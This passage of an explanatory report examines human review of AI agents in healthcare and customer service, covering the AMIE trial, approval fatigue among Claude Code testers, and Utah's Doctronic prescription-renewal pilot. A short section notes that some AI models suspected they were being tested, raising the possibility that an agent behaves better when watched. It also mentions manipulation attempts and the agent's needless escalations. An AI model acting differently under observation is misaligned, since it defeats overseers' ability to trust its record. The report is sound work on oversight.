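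### A supervised trial with real patients

AMIE has since talked to real patients at a primary-care practice in Boston. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 people chatted with it up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. A physician watched every conversation live on a shared screen, with instructions to stop it if, for example, the patient was in danger or became very distressed.

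The supervisors did not stop any of the conversations. On three occasions they spoke to the patient: once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE, which had referred to a past operation as upcoming.

The supervisors never stopped a chat, which is encouraging about AMIE but is little evidence of how well they catch mistakes. Nobody planted an error to test them, so AMIE may have been safe or they may have missed its mistakes. They were also looking for immediate danger. For ten of the 98 patients who later saw a doctor, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses left out the one that later records supported, and a person watching the chat could hardly have known that at the time.

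Before the appointment, the practice sent the transcript and a summary to the doctor or nurse practitioner due to see the patient, not always the patient's regular one. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, these clinicians said they hadn't had a chance to read either. They weren't approving an action, and they still saw the patient themselves. But a clinic that relies on the next clinician to catch an agent's mistakes should first find out how often that clinician reads the transcript or summary.

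### When two heads are worse than one

Emanuel and his co-authors based their warning about reviewers largely on pooled experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the main collection, analysed 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks. MIT Sloan explains that combinations did better at creating content and where people were better than the AI to begin with.

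Matching the better of the human and the agent is a demanding standard. Suppose an agent handles 90% of renewals correctly, a doctor working alone 95%, and the doctor reviewing the agent 93%. The pair does worse than the doctor alone, but review still cuts errors from 10 to 7 in every 100 renewals. A clinic that has already decided to use the agent should compare the pair with the agent alone. The two comparisons are the same only when the agent is better than the doctor, and in that case the pooled results count against prior review.

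All the experiments predate today's agents, and their tasks vary so much that no clinic can predict its own result from the average. Their findings are still consistent with those for AMIE, where reviewers improved weaker drafts more than stronger ones.

People can still improve the results of a system that is more accurate than they are, provided they get different cases wrong. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, made by people and AI models on over 2,100 written cases, in which mixed groups were more accurate than either doctors or models alone. Approving an agent's draft is very different from pooling diagnoses, because a doctor who starts from the agent's answer probably loses some of the independence that made the pooling work.

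### How approval becomes a habit

The largest count of missed errors comes from software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command on the user's computer. For a coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one ordinary permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

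Anthropic published this result to explain why it was replacing most manual approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human reviewers do poorly. The testers also worked in a practice environment, with none of their own files at risk. A doctor whose licence is at stake has more reason to read the request. Still, the command was meant to be obvious, and a missing question about spironolactone is harder to spot.

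In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes before starting work. They may find plans easier to judge than single commands, or they may just have stronger opinions about them. Either way, asking for fewer, larger approvals seems worth testing in a clinic.

In an earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, new users let the agent run without approving its steps in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose as they gained experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often when something seemed wrong. They seem to review fewer steps in advance and instead monitor the agent as it works.

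We can't tell whether that is good judgment or complacency without knowing what they miss, and a record of clicks doesn't show this. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the product, so that the remaining users were the more trusting ones. The study mostly concerns software work, where a developer can often test the result and restore the old version.

These detection rates change the earlier calculations substantially. The table uses the same invented error rates and costs, changing only the share of errors caught.

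| Share of errors caught | Harm prevented per renewal, for a $15 review | Average loss at which reviewing refunds pays |
|---|---|---|
| 60%: the earlier assumption | $120 | $250 |
| 35%: the most that Biro's doctors caught of any one error | $70 | about $430 |
| 13.6%: Anthropic's testers overall | $27 | about $1,100 |
| 5%: the same testers after 50 or more requests | $10 | $3,000 |

Doctors reviewing renewals may not behave like paid testers approving commands, but the table shows that reviewing dangerous actions can be worthwhile even with quite poor reviewers. Prior review of renewals fails to cover its cost only in the last row. The margin is smaller than it seems, though, because reviewers also block correct renewals. If they block 1% of correct renewals, at the $1,000 each assumed earlier, the cost of a review rises to about $25, which a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors barely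 covers.

### Why errors get past a reader

The rarity of mistakes is probably the hardest cause of missed ones to remove. If an agent makes one mistake in 100 renewals, a doctor who approves them all unread will be right 99 times and may not hear about the mistake for weeks. Biro and colleagues suggest that complacency grows as a system becomes more reliable, and that the many sound drafts in their test may have made the doctors less vigilant.

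That undermines the earlier calculation's assumption that the agent's error rate and the reviewer's detection rate are independent. Suppose the agent improves from one error in 100 to one in 200, and the doctor, who now sees fewer mistakes, catches 20% of them instead of 35%. The value of each review falls from $70 to $20. If the doctor still caught 35%, it would fall only to $35.

Heavy workloads make this worse. Biro and colleagues say that overstretched doctors may eagerly adopt anything that promises relief, despite the risks. In their test, 80% of the doctors agreed that the drafts had reduced their mental workload, which may mean that they had stopped doing some of the checking.

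Errors are also harder to spot in fluent writing. Older speech-recognition software often makes obvious mistakes, such as garbled phrases, and a doctor who dictated the note may remember what it should say. According to *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That fall of nearly nine-tenths is far better than anything in the table. The reply about the child's stomach bug had no garbled phrase to notice, because it was ordinary advice about stomach viruses sent to the wrong child.

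The last reason reviewers miss mistakes is that some mistakes are omissions. *For the record* notes that recognising missing information is harder than correcting something on the page. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) makes a similar point about replies to patients, where a busy clinician has to go beyond the patient's question and apply some other checklist unprompted.

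The man on lisinopril is an extreme example. If he forgot to mention spironolactone and no record shows it, the draft agrees with everything on the doctor's screen, so rereading it won't help. The doctor would have to call and ask him, and a clinic that allows one minute per renewal effectively rules that out.

### Which improvements researchers have tested

The best direct evidence is for attaching a warning to the advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested such a warning with 72 doctors who had also had AI training. Each doctor worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which was deliberately wrong in three. To help them judge when to doubt the advice, one group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a red, amber or green light for each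 case. Three AI models from different families supplied the ratings behind the light.

Doctors with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, though the uncertainty range is wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Because the doctors got both warnings together, it's unclear which one helped. The score also measured reasoning as a whole, not the share of wrong suggestions the doctors rejected. The light's reliability would depend on the models behind it. If all three overlooked the same drug interaction, a green light could make the doctor less careful than no light at all.

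Official bodies, including the FDA, support showing reviewers the evidence, but the studies here don't isolate its effect. Vedadi and colleagues put the transcript next to AMIE's note, and reviewers corrected invented details. No comparison group worked without the transcript, so the study can't show how much it helped. Evidence also can't help clinicians who haven't had time to open it, a more basic problem seen in the Boston trial.

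Asking reviewers for their own judgment before they see the agent's draft should preserve some of their independence. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested ways for 70 clinicians to work with AI on diagnosis. But diagnosing a patient with an AI partner is different from approving dozens of renewals in an afternoon, and a trial of renewal review would need to count how many wrong renewals the reviewers stopped. The method also saves little time, because a doctor who decides on a renewal before seeing the draft has already done most of the work the draft was meant to save. A clinic might reasonably ask for this in one case out of 20, chosen at random.

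Researchers have so far used planted errors mainly to measure what people miss, as Biro's team and Anthropic did, rather than to make people more alert. Planting errors regularly and giving reviewers prompt feedback might counteract the tendency to miss rare errors, because reviewers would have more to find. To test this, a clinic would need to compare reviewers who get the planted cases and feedback with reviewers who don't, and score both groups on a separate set of planted errors.

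The evidence for smaller queues is the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test. It is only suggestive, because the testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from those who saw the dangerous command early, for instance by clicking faster. A clinic could test whether smaller queues help by giving some doctors batches of 20 renewals and others batches of 100.

Software can also check the drafts before a person sees them. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails* describes a system that looks up local context and uses a detailed list of error types to flag problems in replies to patients. The evaluation measured how well the software found errors, but not whether doctors then fixed more of them or reviewed the drafts less carefully because the software had already checked them.

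### Measuring detection in a live queue

In the experiments, reviewers caught from 5% to nearly 90% of mistakes, depending on the task. A clinic needs to know the rate for its own doctors reviewing its own agent's drafts on a normal working day, and more simulations would only narrow the range a little.

A healthcare provider could measure how often doctors catch an agent's mistakes by planting wrong drafts in the real review queue at a realistic rate, say one in 100. Some should contain a visible mistake, such as a doubled dose, and others should omit something that a doctor could find by checking the record. If the doctor approves a planted draft, the software must stop it before it reaches the pharmacy. Anthropic did something similar by changing only the text of the request, so that approving it never ran a dangerous command.

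The clinic should record how long reviewers spend on each draft and where the draft was in the queue, and report how often they catch each kind of error. It also needs to know how often doctors make correct drafts wrong. To find out, it could have independent doctors with access to the full record examine a sample of the changes, including some where the reviewer refused a renewal.

A useful estimate doesn't require a huge number of planted errors. If doctors catch 35 of 100, the true catch rate is probably between about 26% and 45%. That range is narrow enough to decide whether review is worthwhile in most of the examples here. With only 20 planted errors, the range would be about twice as wide.

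Customer service needs this measurement at least as much. None of the experiments above had support staff approving refunds or account changes. The study of 5,172 support workers measured how many problems they solved per hour, not how many wrong suggestions they passed on to customers. Support staff may be better at catching wrong refunds than doctors are at catching medical mistakes, because the order and the payment are on the screen. They may also be worse, because a $40 mistake isn't worth much thought.

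A shop that plants errors to test its reviewers would get results faster than a clinic, because it handles more cases. With 2,000 refund requests a day and one planted error in every 100, the shop would have 100 test results in five days. At the same rate, a clinic that handles 100 prescription renewals a day would need 100 days.

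## Does a good record under review justify removing the review?

Under staged autonomy, the state lets an agent send unchecked renewals because it did well while physicians checked every one. Utah has released enough figures on Doctronic's agent to test this reasoning.

### The first five months in Utah

In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the agent's first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, for example when the patient needed a new blood test. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

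These percentages have different denominators, so it helps to apply them to 1,000 cases:

| What happened | Cases out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The agent recommended renewal and the physician agreed | 655 |
| The agent recommended renewal and the physician wanted more information | 65 |
| The agent escalated and the physician agreed | 193 |
| The agent escalated and the physician found it too cautious | 87 |

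The physician agreed with the agent in 848 cases, or about 85% of the total. The 65 cases in the second row matter most for safety, because without a reviewer the agent would have sent those renewals.

Doctronic publicly cites a higher figure, 97%. According to Fierce Healthcare, this is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians found appropriate based on the information the agent had gathered. The second physician reviewed each renewal that the first had questioned. Out of every 100 recommended renewals, the first physician approved 91, the second approved about six of the other nine, and neither approved the remaining three.

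The second opinion could only raise the score, because nobody sent the 91 approved renewals to a second physician, who would presumably have questioned some of them. If the two physicians are interchangeable and judge independently, the second would question about six of those 91, since the first questioned six that the second approved. Both would then approve only about 85 out of 100.

State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as with each other. The same estimate supports this claim. Two physicians would give the same answer in 88 cases out of 100 (both approving in 85 and both raising a question in three), and the first physician agreed with the agent in 91.

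It also casts doubt on pass marks such as Legion Health's 98%. When two physicians disagree, an agent can agree with only one of them. If they disagree in 12 cases out of 100, even a perfect agent would agree with each physician in at most 94 on average. Legion's physicians may be more consistent because its drugs and patients are more alike. If the physicians aren't more consistent, an agent could reach 98% only if they tended to defer to it.

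All these judgments came from Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent review.

### Thirteen renewals with safety concerns

Later figures, for January to September, come from data that Doctronic reported to the state. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data, and the public radio station KUER published them on 22 October. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 refill requests, and the agent completed fewer than 600. Thirteen of the renewals that physicians reviewed raised safety concerns on which both reviewers disagreed with the agent.

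The agent therefore completed at most 26% of requests. This is well below the 72% in the data sheet, but the two figures probably count different things. A request can end before the agent makes any recommendation, for instance if the drug isn't on the list or the patient gives up during the identity check. The 26% measures how much of the demand the agent meets, not how often it is right.

There is still little evidence. In nine months, the agent completed fewer than 600 renewals across nine medication groups, an average of under 67 per group. Each group needs 250 to leave the first phase, and in late April, Deseret News (2026) reported that the agent had not yet reached that number in all nine. At the pace of those nine months, completing the required 2,250 renewals would take almost three years, even if patients' requests were spread evenly across the groups.

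The 13 renewals are harder to turn into a rate because Nonalgorithmic doesn't say how many renewals physicians reviewed. The rate is about 2% if they reviewed 600 and 3% if they reviewed 430. The higher rate would equal the share that neither physician approved in the first five months.

The 13 safety concerns do not mean that 13 patients were injured, because in the first phase a physician had to authorise each renewal before it reached the pharmacy and could stop the bad ones. The company's statement that there were no adverse events covers the agent and its reviewers together, so it is weak evidence of how the agent would do alone. A state considering removing the reviewers needs to know how many unsafe renewals the agent proposed, including those a physician stopped.

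At a rate of 2%, an agent working alone would send about 200 such renewals in every 10,000. Many might do no harm. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that Doctronic had rated the risk in its reported disagreements from none to "minor-to-moderate". But the company made those ratings itself, and they covered only the early cases.

### The study before the launch

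Utah had even less evidence when it approved the programme. In July 2025, Doctronic's scientists compared the agent with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth cases. The agent's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The treatment figure helped inform Utah's decision, according to Medical Economics (2026). The Associated Press reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer that no outside researchers had reviewed the study.

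The agent and the clinician gave different diagnoses in 95 cases but different treatment plans in only four, so in at least 91 cases they disagreed on the diagnosis and still recommended matching treatment. This can easily happen in urgent care, where patients with different viral infections may get the same advice to rest, drink fluids and come back if they get worse. Agreement on treatment is therefore a fairly easy test to pass.

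The study also didn't test renewals. Urgent-care patients want to know what is causing a new complaint, but the man on lisinopril has no complaint, and the agent has to find out whether anything has changed since his last prescription. Fortune (2026) left out this distinction and reported Doctronic's claim simply as a 99.2% match with clinicians' decisions. In the same article, John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, argued that even a small error rate can cause real harm at scale. An error rate of 0.8% would mean 8,000 wrong decisions in a million renewals.

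Michelle Mello published the best-known criticism of this evidence in *JAMA Health Forum* on 19 March 2026. According to a Stanford summary, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the agent was deployed with limited evidence of its performance and no plan to evaluate it independently afterwards or to publish Doctronic's own findings. The state, which lists Mello as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group, has since published some results and begun an outside check, but her criticism of the evidence before launch remains valid.

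### How much a clean record can prove

Suppose the reviews had gone perfectly and no patient had come to serious harm. If the true rate of serious harm is *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* renewals is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how high *r* could be before a clean record became too much of a coincidence, which by convention means a chance below 5%. The answer is close to 3 divided by *n*:

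| Renewals without serious harm | Highest rate that the record can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2%, or about 1 in 84 |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or about 1 in 420 |
| 2,250 | 0.13%, or about 1 in 750 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The first two rows match the first two phases of Doctronic's contract. An agent that seriously harmed one patient in 100 would still have about an 8% chance of completing 250 renewals without seriously harming anyone. Ruling out a serious harm rate of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 cases without serious harm, which would take Doctronic more than 37 years at its pace from January to September.

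These rates are upper limits, so an agent with 250 clean renewals may well have a true rate far below 1 in 84. Family doctors don't have to prove a rate of 1 in 10,000 before renewing lisinopril, but it is reasonable to ask more of the agent because a fault in it affects everyone who uses it, while a careless doctor can harm only their own patients.

The calculation also assumes that someone notices the harm. Unlike injuries, unsafe decisions come to light only if the reviewers notice them. If reviewers catch 35% of unsafe decisions, the highest detection rate for any single error in Biro's test, then 250 renewals with no problems found put the upper limit on the rate of unsafe decisions at 3.4%, not 1.2%.

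Another assumption is that each renewal is separate evidence. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", with many people coming back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If 250 renewals came from 100 patients, and the main danger was something about the patient, such as failing kidneys, the limit would be nearer 3%. Utah worsened this problem by switching from counting patients to counting prescriptions, although counting by medication group was an improvement.

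Chance also affects which agents pass a test based on agreement. To score above 98% in 250 cases, an agent can have at most four disagreements. An agent with a true agreement rate of 97% would average seven or eight disagreements, but would still pass about 13% of the time. An agent with a true rate of 99% would fail about 11% of the time. The state's slides mention about 40 new pilot proposals. If 40 agents with a true rate of 97% took this test, about five would pass.

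Legion's second stage is a much better filter. It allows nine disagreements in 1,000 cases, and the 97% agent would have about 30. The agent's chance of passing is below one in 100,000. But the agent sends those 1,000 renewals before anyone reviews them, so physicians would find out about the 30 disagreements after the patients had their prescriptions.

### When the agent and the doctor agree on the wrong answer

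A larger sample would narrow the range around the concordance rate, but it wouldn't show that the agreed answers were right. If an agent is right in a fraction *a* of cases and the doctor in a fraction *b*, their agreement can't exceed 1 minus the difference between *a* and *b*. An agent that is right 99% of the time can agree with a doctor who is right 95% of the time in at most 96% of cases. If the test required 98% agreement, this agent would fail because it is more accurate than the doctor, while an agent that gave the same answers as the doctor, including the mistakes, would score 100%.

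Real gaps can be much wider. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares physicians with an AI system called Doctorina on 150 primary-care cases that had a reference diagnosis. Doctorina's first-choice diagnosis matched the reference in 82% of cases, compared with 57% for the physicians. With those accuracy rates, Doctorina and a typical physician could have agreed in at most about 75% of cases. A regulator who looked only at how often they agreed might have required more supervision of Doctorina by physicians, who were less accurate.

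Renewals are probably not like that, because most of them should be approved. The greater danger is that the physician and the agent miss the same thing. Utah's physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the agent had gathered. If neither they nor the agent knows about the man's spironolactone, his renewal counts as an agreement.

In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes what other information the agent may lack. The agent searches Surescripts, a prescription network that records what pharmacies dispensed. A patient's full medical record may also show falling kidney function, a recent pregnancy, a bad reaction after one dose, or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. The office argues that this matters less for Doctronic because its drug list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list itself seems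 to contradict this. Nonalgorithmic points out that levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug, need blood tests to be used safely. Doctors also normally check potassium in patients on lisinopril or spironolactone. Jaiswal and colleagues note that public materials don't show that the agent can see laboratory results or physicians' notes.

### Different patients and a different agent

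The office admits in the same memorandum that it can't yet describe the programme's safety with confidence, partly because of "an unknown self-selection bias in users". The first people to pay $4 for an AI renewal may be younger and more comfortable typing out their medical history than later users. They may also be sicker, if they came because they no longer had a doctor. Either way, 250 of these early users are not a random sample of the patients the agent will see in its second year.

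Requests can also change because of the agent. Once patients learn that reporting a new symptom leads to a delay, some will leave it out. Outside testers who tried to manipulate Doctronic's agent found potential weaknesses, although the state thinks the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely. Few early patients had reason to try such tricks, so their renewals are poor evidence of how the agent would handle people who do try them.

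Pavelle also hopes to add drugs, such as injectables and diabetes medicines, once the agent has proved safe. A regulator could learn very little about how safely the agent would handle insulin from a good record with statins.

The agent has already changed. In May the state proposed that, before renewing any of three drugs that prevent blood clots, the agent should ask about unusual bruising, black stools, recent aspirin use and planned operations, and send any case with a "yes" answer to a physician. The change is sensible, but earlier renewals of those drugs are evidence about an agent that asked different questions. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it escalated unnecessarily. That tuning may also make the agent approve more cases that it was right to escalate, and the 91% agreement rate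 describes the agent before any such change. The state has said that it isn't rushing to reduce the agent's overcaution.

Mello worries about the same thing over a longer period. TechTarget reports her warning that once a system is in use, its vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny it received before adoption. Utah's slides list "model drift", a gradual change in how well a model performs, among the things a permanent system of oversight should assess.

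Some AI models have expressed suspicion during evaluations that they were being tested, and that suspicion might change how they behave. Nobody has shown that a renewal agent is more careful when physicians review its work, but a good record under review couldn't rule that out.

### Making the record more convincing

The cheapest improvement is to change who reviews the agent's decisions and what they see. Physicians who don't work for Doctronic could decide a sample of requests without seeing the agent's answer, and a third could settle cases where two disagree. This would separate the agent's mistakes from ordinary differences of opinion among physicians. Some reviewers should also see the patient's full record or call the patient, because otherwise they will miss whatever the agent missed.

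For now the state is relying on ten volunteer clinicians to check Doctronic's figures, according to Nonalgorithmic. Volunteers are independent, but they also need time for their own patients. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that one member asked at the June meeting how to give clinicians an incentive to spend time evaluating AI. One answer would be to pay them from a fee on the companies and have the state choose the reviewers.

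Only follow-up can show what happened to the patients. A clinic could message everyone 30 days after a renewal, and check hospital and laboratory records where patients consent. It would need a comparison group, because some people on blood thinners bleed even when their prescriptions are renewed carefully. If 1% of similar patients normally go into hospital within 90 days, a study would need about 7,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5%. Doctronic is currently too small in Utah to run a study of that size, but several companies and states could do it together if they measured the same outcomes and pooled the results.

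After prior review ends, reviewers should spend their time where a mistake would do the most damage. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 renewals a month and a fault makes one in 500 dangerous. A 10% random sample has a 19% chance of including a dangerous renewal in a given month, and a 72% chance over six months. If reviewers notice only 35% of the dangerous renewals they read, the chance of finding one within six months falls to 35%.

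Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 renewals are for blood thinners and other riskier drugs. Physicians could review all of those and a random 5% of the rest, 145 in total, which is 45 more reviews a month. They would then see every dangerous renewal in the riskier group soon after the agent sent it. When the clinic estimates the overall error rate, each error in the 5% sample should count as 20. Otherwise, the clinic would overstate the share of errors that involve riskier drugs.

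An update needs a different test. The company can run the new version on several thousand stored cases and have physicians read only those where its decision differs from the old version's. If 60 out of 5,000 differ, reading them takes a day or two. But stored cases contain only the answers to questions the old version asked, so they can't show whether the new version takes a good history. To test that, the company would need actors, simulated patients or a new period of prior review.

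Rules for returning to prior review, like the pass marks, have to allow for chance. Suppose two serious errors in a monthly sample of 100 bring back prior review. If the agent's true rate of serious errors rises to 3%, there is an 80% chance of triggering the rule in the first month. But an agent with a steady rate of 0.5% would also trigger it in about one month in 11, and would have a two-in-three chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Reading a second sample within a few days of the first alarm would identify most false alarms without much delay, provided that reviewers check new renewals in the meantime.

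### Why refunds need much less evidence

The earlier calculation for prior review compared *p* × *d* × *h* with the cost *c*. The product *p* × *d* is how often a reviewer catches an error, and if the reviewer has caught none in *n* cases, that rate is at most about 3/*n*. Continuing the same review is therefore worth at most about 3*h*/*n* per case, which is less than its cost once *n* exceeds 3*h*/*c*.

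With the invented figures from earlier, a $40 refund that costs $3 to review needs 40 clean cases to justify removing review. A renewal with an average harm of $20,000 and a $15 review needs 4,000, more than three times the 1,250 patients in Doctronic's first two phases. If the errors that matter cost $1 million each, the renewal needs 200,000.

This rule shows when a particular kind of review is no longer worth doing. It doesn't show that the agent is safe, because reviewers who approve everything will also produce a clean run. A shop can accept that uncertainty because each possible loss is small and a daily cap limits the total. A clinic in the same position should improve the review or limit the agent to fewer drugs.

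A shop can also find out more easily whether a refund was right. Its payment records show whether the customer had already been refunded, and warehouse staff can see whether a returned kettle was broken, so the shop doesn't have to rely on a manager agreeing with the agent. With 2,000 requests a day, it would have 30,000 cases in 15 days. But customers who discover that the agent never asks for a photograph may start reporting more broken kettles, so it is worth reviewing a small random sample of decisions, including refusals, for as long as the agent has the refund tool.

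Cutting off Ana's electricity over a disputed €300 is much closer to the renewal. If a wrongful disconnection does €5,000 of harm and a review costs €10, the supplier would need 1,500 clean cases to justify dropping the review. That would take more than six years at 20 disconnections a month, and the supplier would probably have replaced the agent several times by then.

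## Can an agent tell which cases need a person?

Once a clinic stops reviewing every renewal, the agent or a rule in the system around it must escalate a case for a doctor to see it before the medicine goes out. Safety then depends more on whether the right cases reach doctors than on how well doctors spot mistakes.

An agent can refer a case needlessly or miss one that needs a person. A doctor who finds a needless referral in the queue may complain. Nobody notices a missed case, because it appears in the log as just another completed renewal.

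While physicians review every case, they can count both the agent's needless escalations and the cases it should have escalated but didn't. Per 1,000 cases in Doctronic's first five months, physicians agreed with 193 of the agent's escalations and questioned 65 of the renewals it recommended. The agent therefore escalated 75% of the 258 cases that physicians thought needed a closer look. The share is about 90% if the missed cases include only renewals that neither of two physicians approved. When full review ends, the company will rarely hear about missed cases but will still hear about needless escalations every day, so it will be tempted to make the agent escalate less.

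### What can trigger an escalation

The simplest trigger is a fixed rule, such as the $200 refund limit mentioned earlier. Anyone can read and test the rule, but it covers only situations that somebody predicted, and it works only if the agent has the relevant facts. For example, a rule about pregnancy won't apply if the record doesn't mention the pregnancy and the agent doesn't ask.

A confidence threshold can cover cases nobody predicted. The agent rates its certainty from 0 to 1, and the software escalates anything below, say, 0.9. This works only if the agent is less certain when it is more likely to be wrong. With the man on lisinopril, everything the agent can see supports renewal, so it has no reason to report doubt. Confidence also doesn't account for the stakes, since 95% certainty is enough for a $40 refund but not for a blood thinner.

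A company can also have a second model read the conversation and hold the action if something looks wrong. That should catch slips, such as the first agent ignoring a patient's report of dizziness. It helps much less when both models have the same incomplete record.

Finally, a patient, pharmacist or customer can ask for a person. A pharmacist may know something the agent doesn't, such as what else the patient collects from the pharmacy. Patients are a weaker safeguard, because someone who feels well and wants their tablets has no reason to ask for a doctor.

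### How strict to be

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 renewals need a doctor. A clinic can choose among three thresholds, with these invented results:

| Threshold | Cases escalated | Needed a doctor | Needless referrals | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Medium | 150 | 16 | 134 | 4 |
| Strict | 400 | 19 | 381 | 1 |

At $15 a review, moving from lenient to medium costs $1,500 and sends a doctor six more of the cases that need one, or $250 per case. Moving from medium to strict costs $1,250 for each extra case. Reviewing the other 600 renewals to find the last such case costs $9,000.

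If each missed case does $20,000 of harm, even that last step is worth the money, as long as the doctor recognises the problem. But at the 35% detection rate used earlier, the clinic would spend about $25,700 for each problem it stopped that way, so it would do better to keep the strict threshold.

However, a stricter threshold also makes real problems rarer among the cases the doctor reads. They make up one referral in five under the lenient threshold but only one in 21 under the strict one, and reviewers seem to catch a smaller share of mistakes when mistakes are rare. If the doctor catches 35% of the problems in the medium queue but only 25% in the strict one, the clinic will stop 5.6 problems with the medium threshold and 4.75 with the strict one, despite paying for 250 more reviews under the strict one.

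A clinic could set different thresholds for different drugs. Using the strict setting for blood thinners and the lenient one for allergy tablets would keep the queue short.

### What a pharmacy record leaves out

A threshold for sending cases to a person doesn't help if the agent lacks the fact that would have triggered it. In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's full medical record. The agent relies on the patient's answers and on Surescripts, which the office calls "a fill record", as opposed to the "clinical narrative" in a full record.

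A fill record also won't include the blood pressure and heart rate readings that show a dose has become too strong. It won't include a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which matters when a patient renews an antidepressant, or a doctor's note that the patient skips doses or may be giving the drug to someone else.

The office set out three options:

- **Option A:** The agent may renew only if it can retrieve the patient's record through a record-sharing network, or if the patient agrees by the second visit to a free telehealth appointment, after which Doctronic keeps its own record.
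- **Option B:** Doctronic must recommend retrieving the record or booking the appointment. The patient may decline, and the company records the reason.
- **Option C:** Nothing changes.

The office had two reasons for recommending Option B besides the comparison with ordinary services described earlier. It thought Option A would add little safety, because the drug list was already cautious and a physician still reviewed every renewal. It also wanted the recorded refusals, which would show what stops records from moving between providers.

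The first reason applies less once Doctronic leaves phase one, because physicians then stop reviewing renewals in advance. Option B also doesn't treat a refusal as a reason to escalate. A patient who declines both the record search and the appointment can still get an automatic renewal, even though the agent has the least information about that patient. Sending those requests to a physician would keep the service open to people without a regular doctor, but each review would cost $15, based on the earlier figures.

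For some drugs, including a few mentioned earlier, the office proposed much firmer rules:

| Drug | Before the agent renews | Physician's involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Questions about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, interacting drugs and planned procedures; current blood results on file | A visit at about day 90, then a review twice a year |
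| Short courses of steroids | The agent may never renew them alone | Each course needs its own active prescription |
| Long-term prednisone, a steroid | No extra questions specified | A visit at day 60, then quarterly, with checks on blood sugar, bone density and the adrenal glands |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | A blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill | A visit at day 90 |
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeats | Removed from the list | Not applicable |

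These rules fit poorly with the office's claim that the drug list was already cautious, since they require laboratory results for four of the drugs on it. The agent may not release a prescription for any of the three clot-preventing drugs without current results. Strictly requiring records for only a few drugs seems a better design than applying Option A or Option B to all 190.

### Can a rule respond to missing data?

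Jaiswal and colleagues object to Utah's approach in their *JAMA Internal Medicine* article, quoted by Nonalgorithmic: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." For example, if a hospital stopped a drug last week and the agent can't see the discharge letter, a rule about discharge letters won't help.

A rule can respond to missing information if its designer knows what should be there, but not if the missing fact is one nobody expects. "Escalate if potassium is high" fails when the agent has no potassium result. "Escalate unless there is a normal potassium result from the past year" works because a missing result triggers escalation. Utah's rules for chlorthalidone and the clot-preventing drugs take this second form.

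The office proposed no such rule for lisinopril or spironolactone. Even with one, the man in the example might have had a normal potassium test in March and started spironolactone in June. The test would satisfy the rule and seem reassuring, and nothing would show that a drug was missing from his record. The clinic could require a new test after any change in medicines, but it would first have to learn about the change.

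Such rules also send more people to a doctor. Patients without a regular doctor are the least likely to have a recent blood test, so many of the people the programme is meant to help would get a referral instead of a renewal. That may well be right for those drugs, but it reduces the benefit Utah expects.

### Testing agents against a company's policy

Customer service has a better-developed way of testing whether agents follow rules. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop and an airline. The shop has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and a written policy. The agent has tools for tasks such as cancelling an order or changing an address, and it can also transfer the customer to a person.

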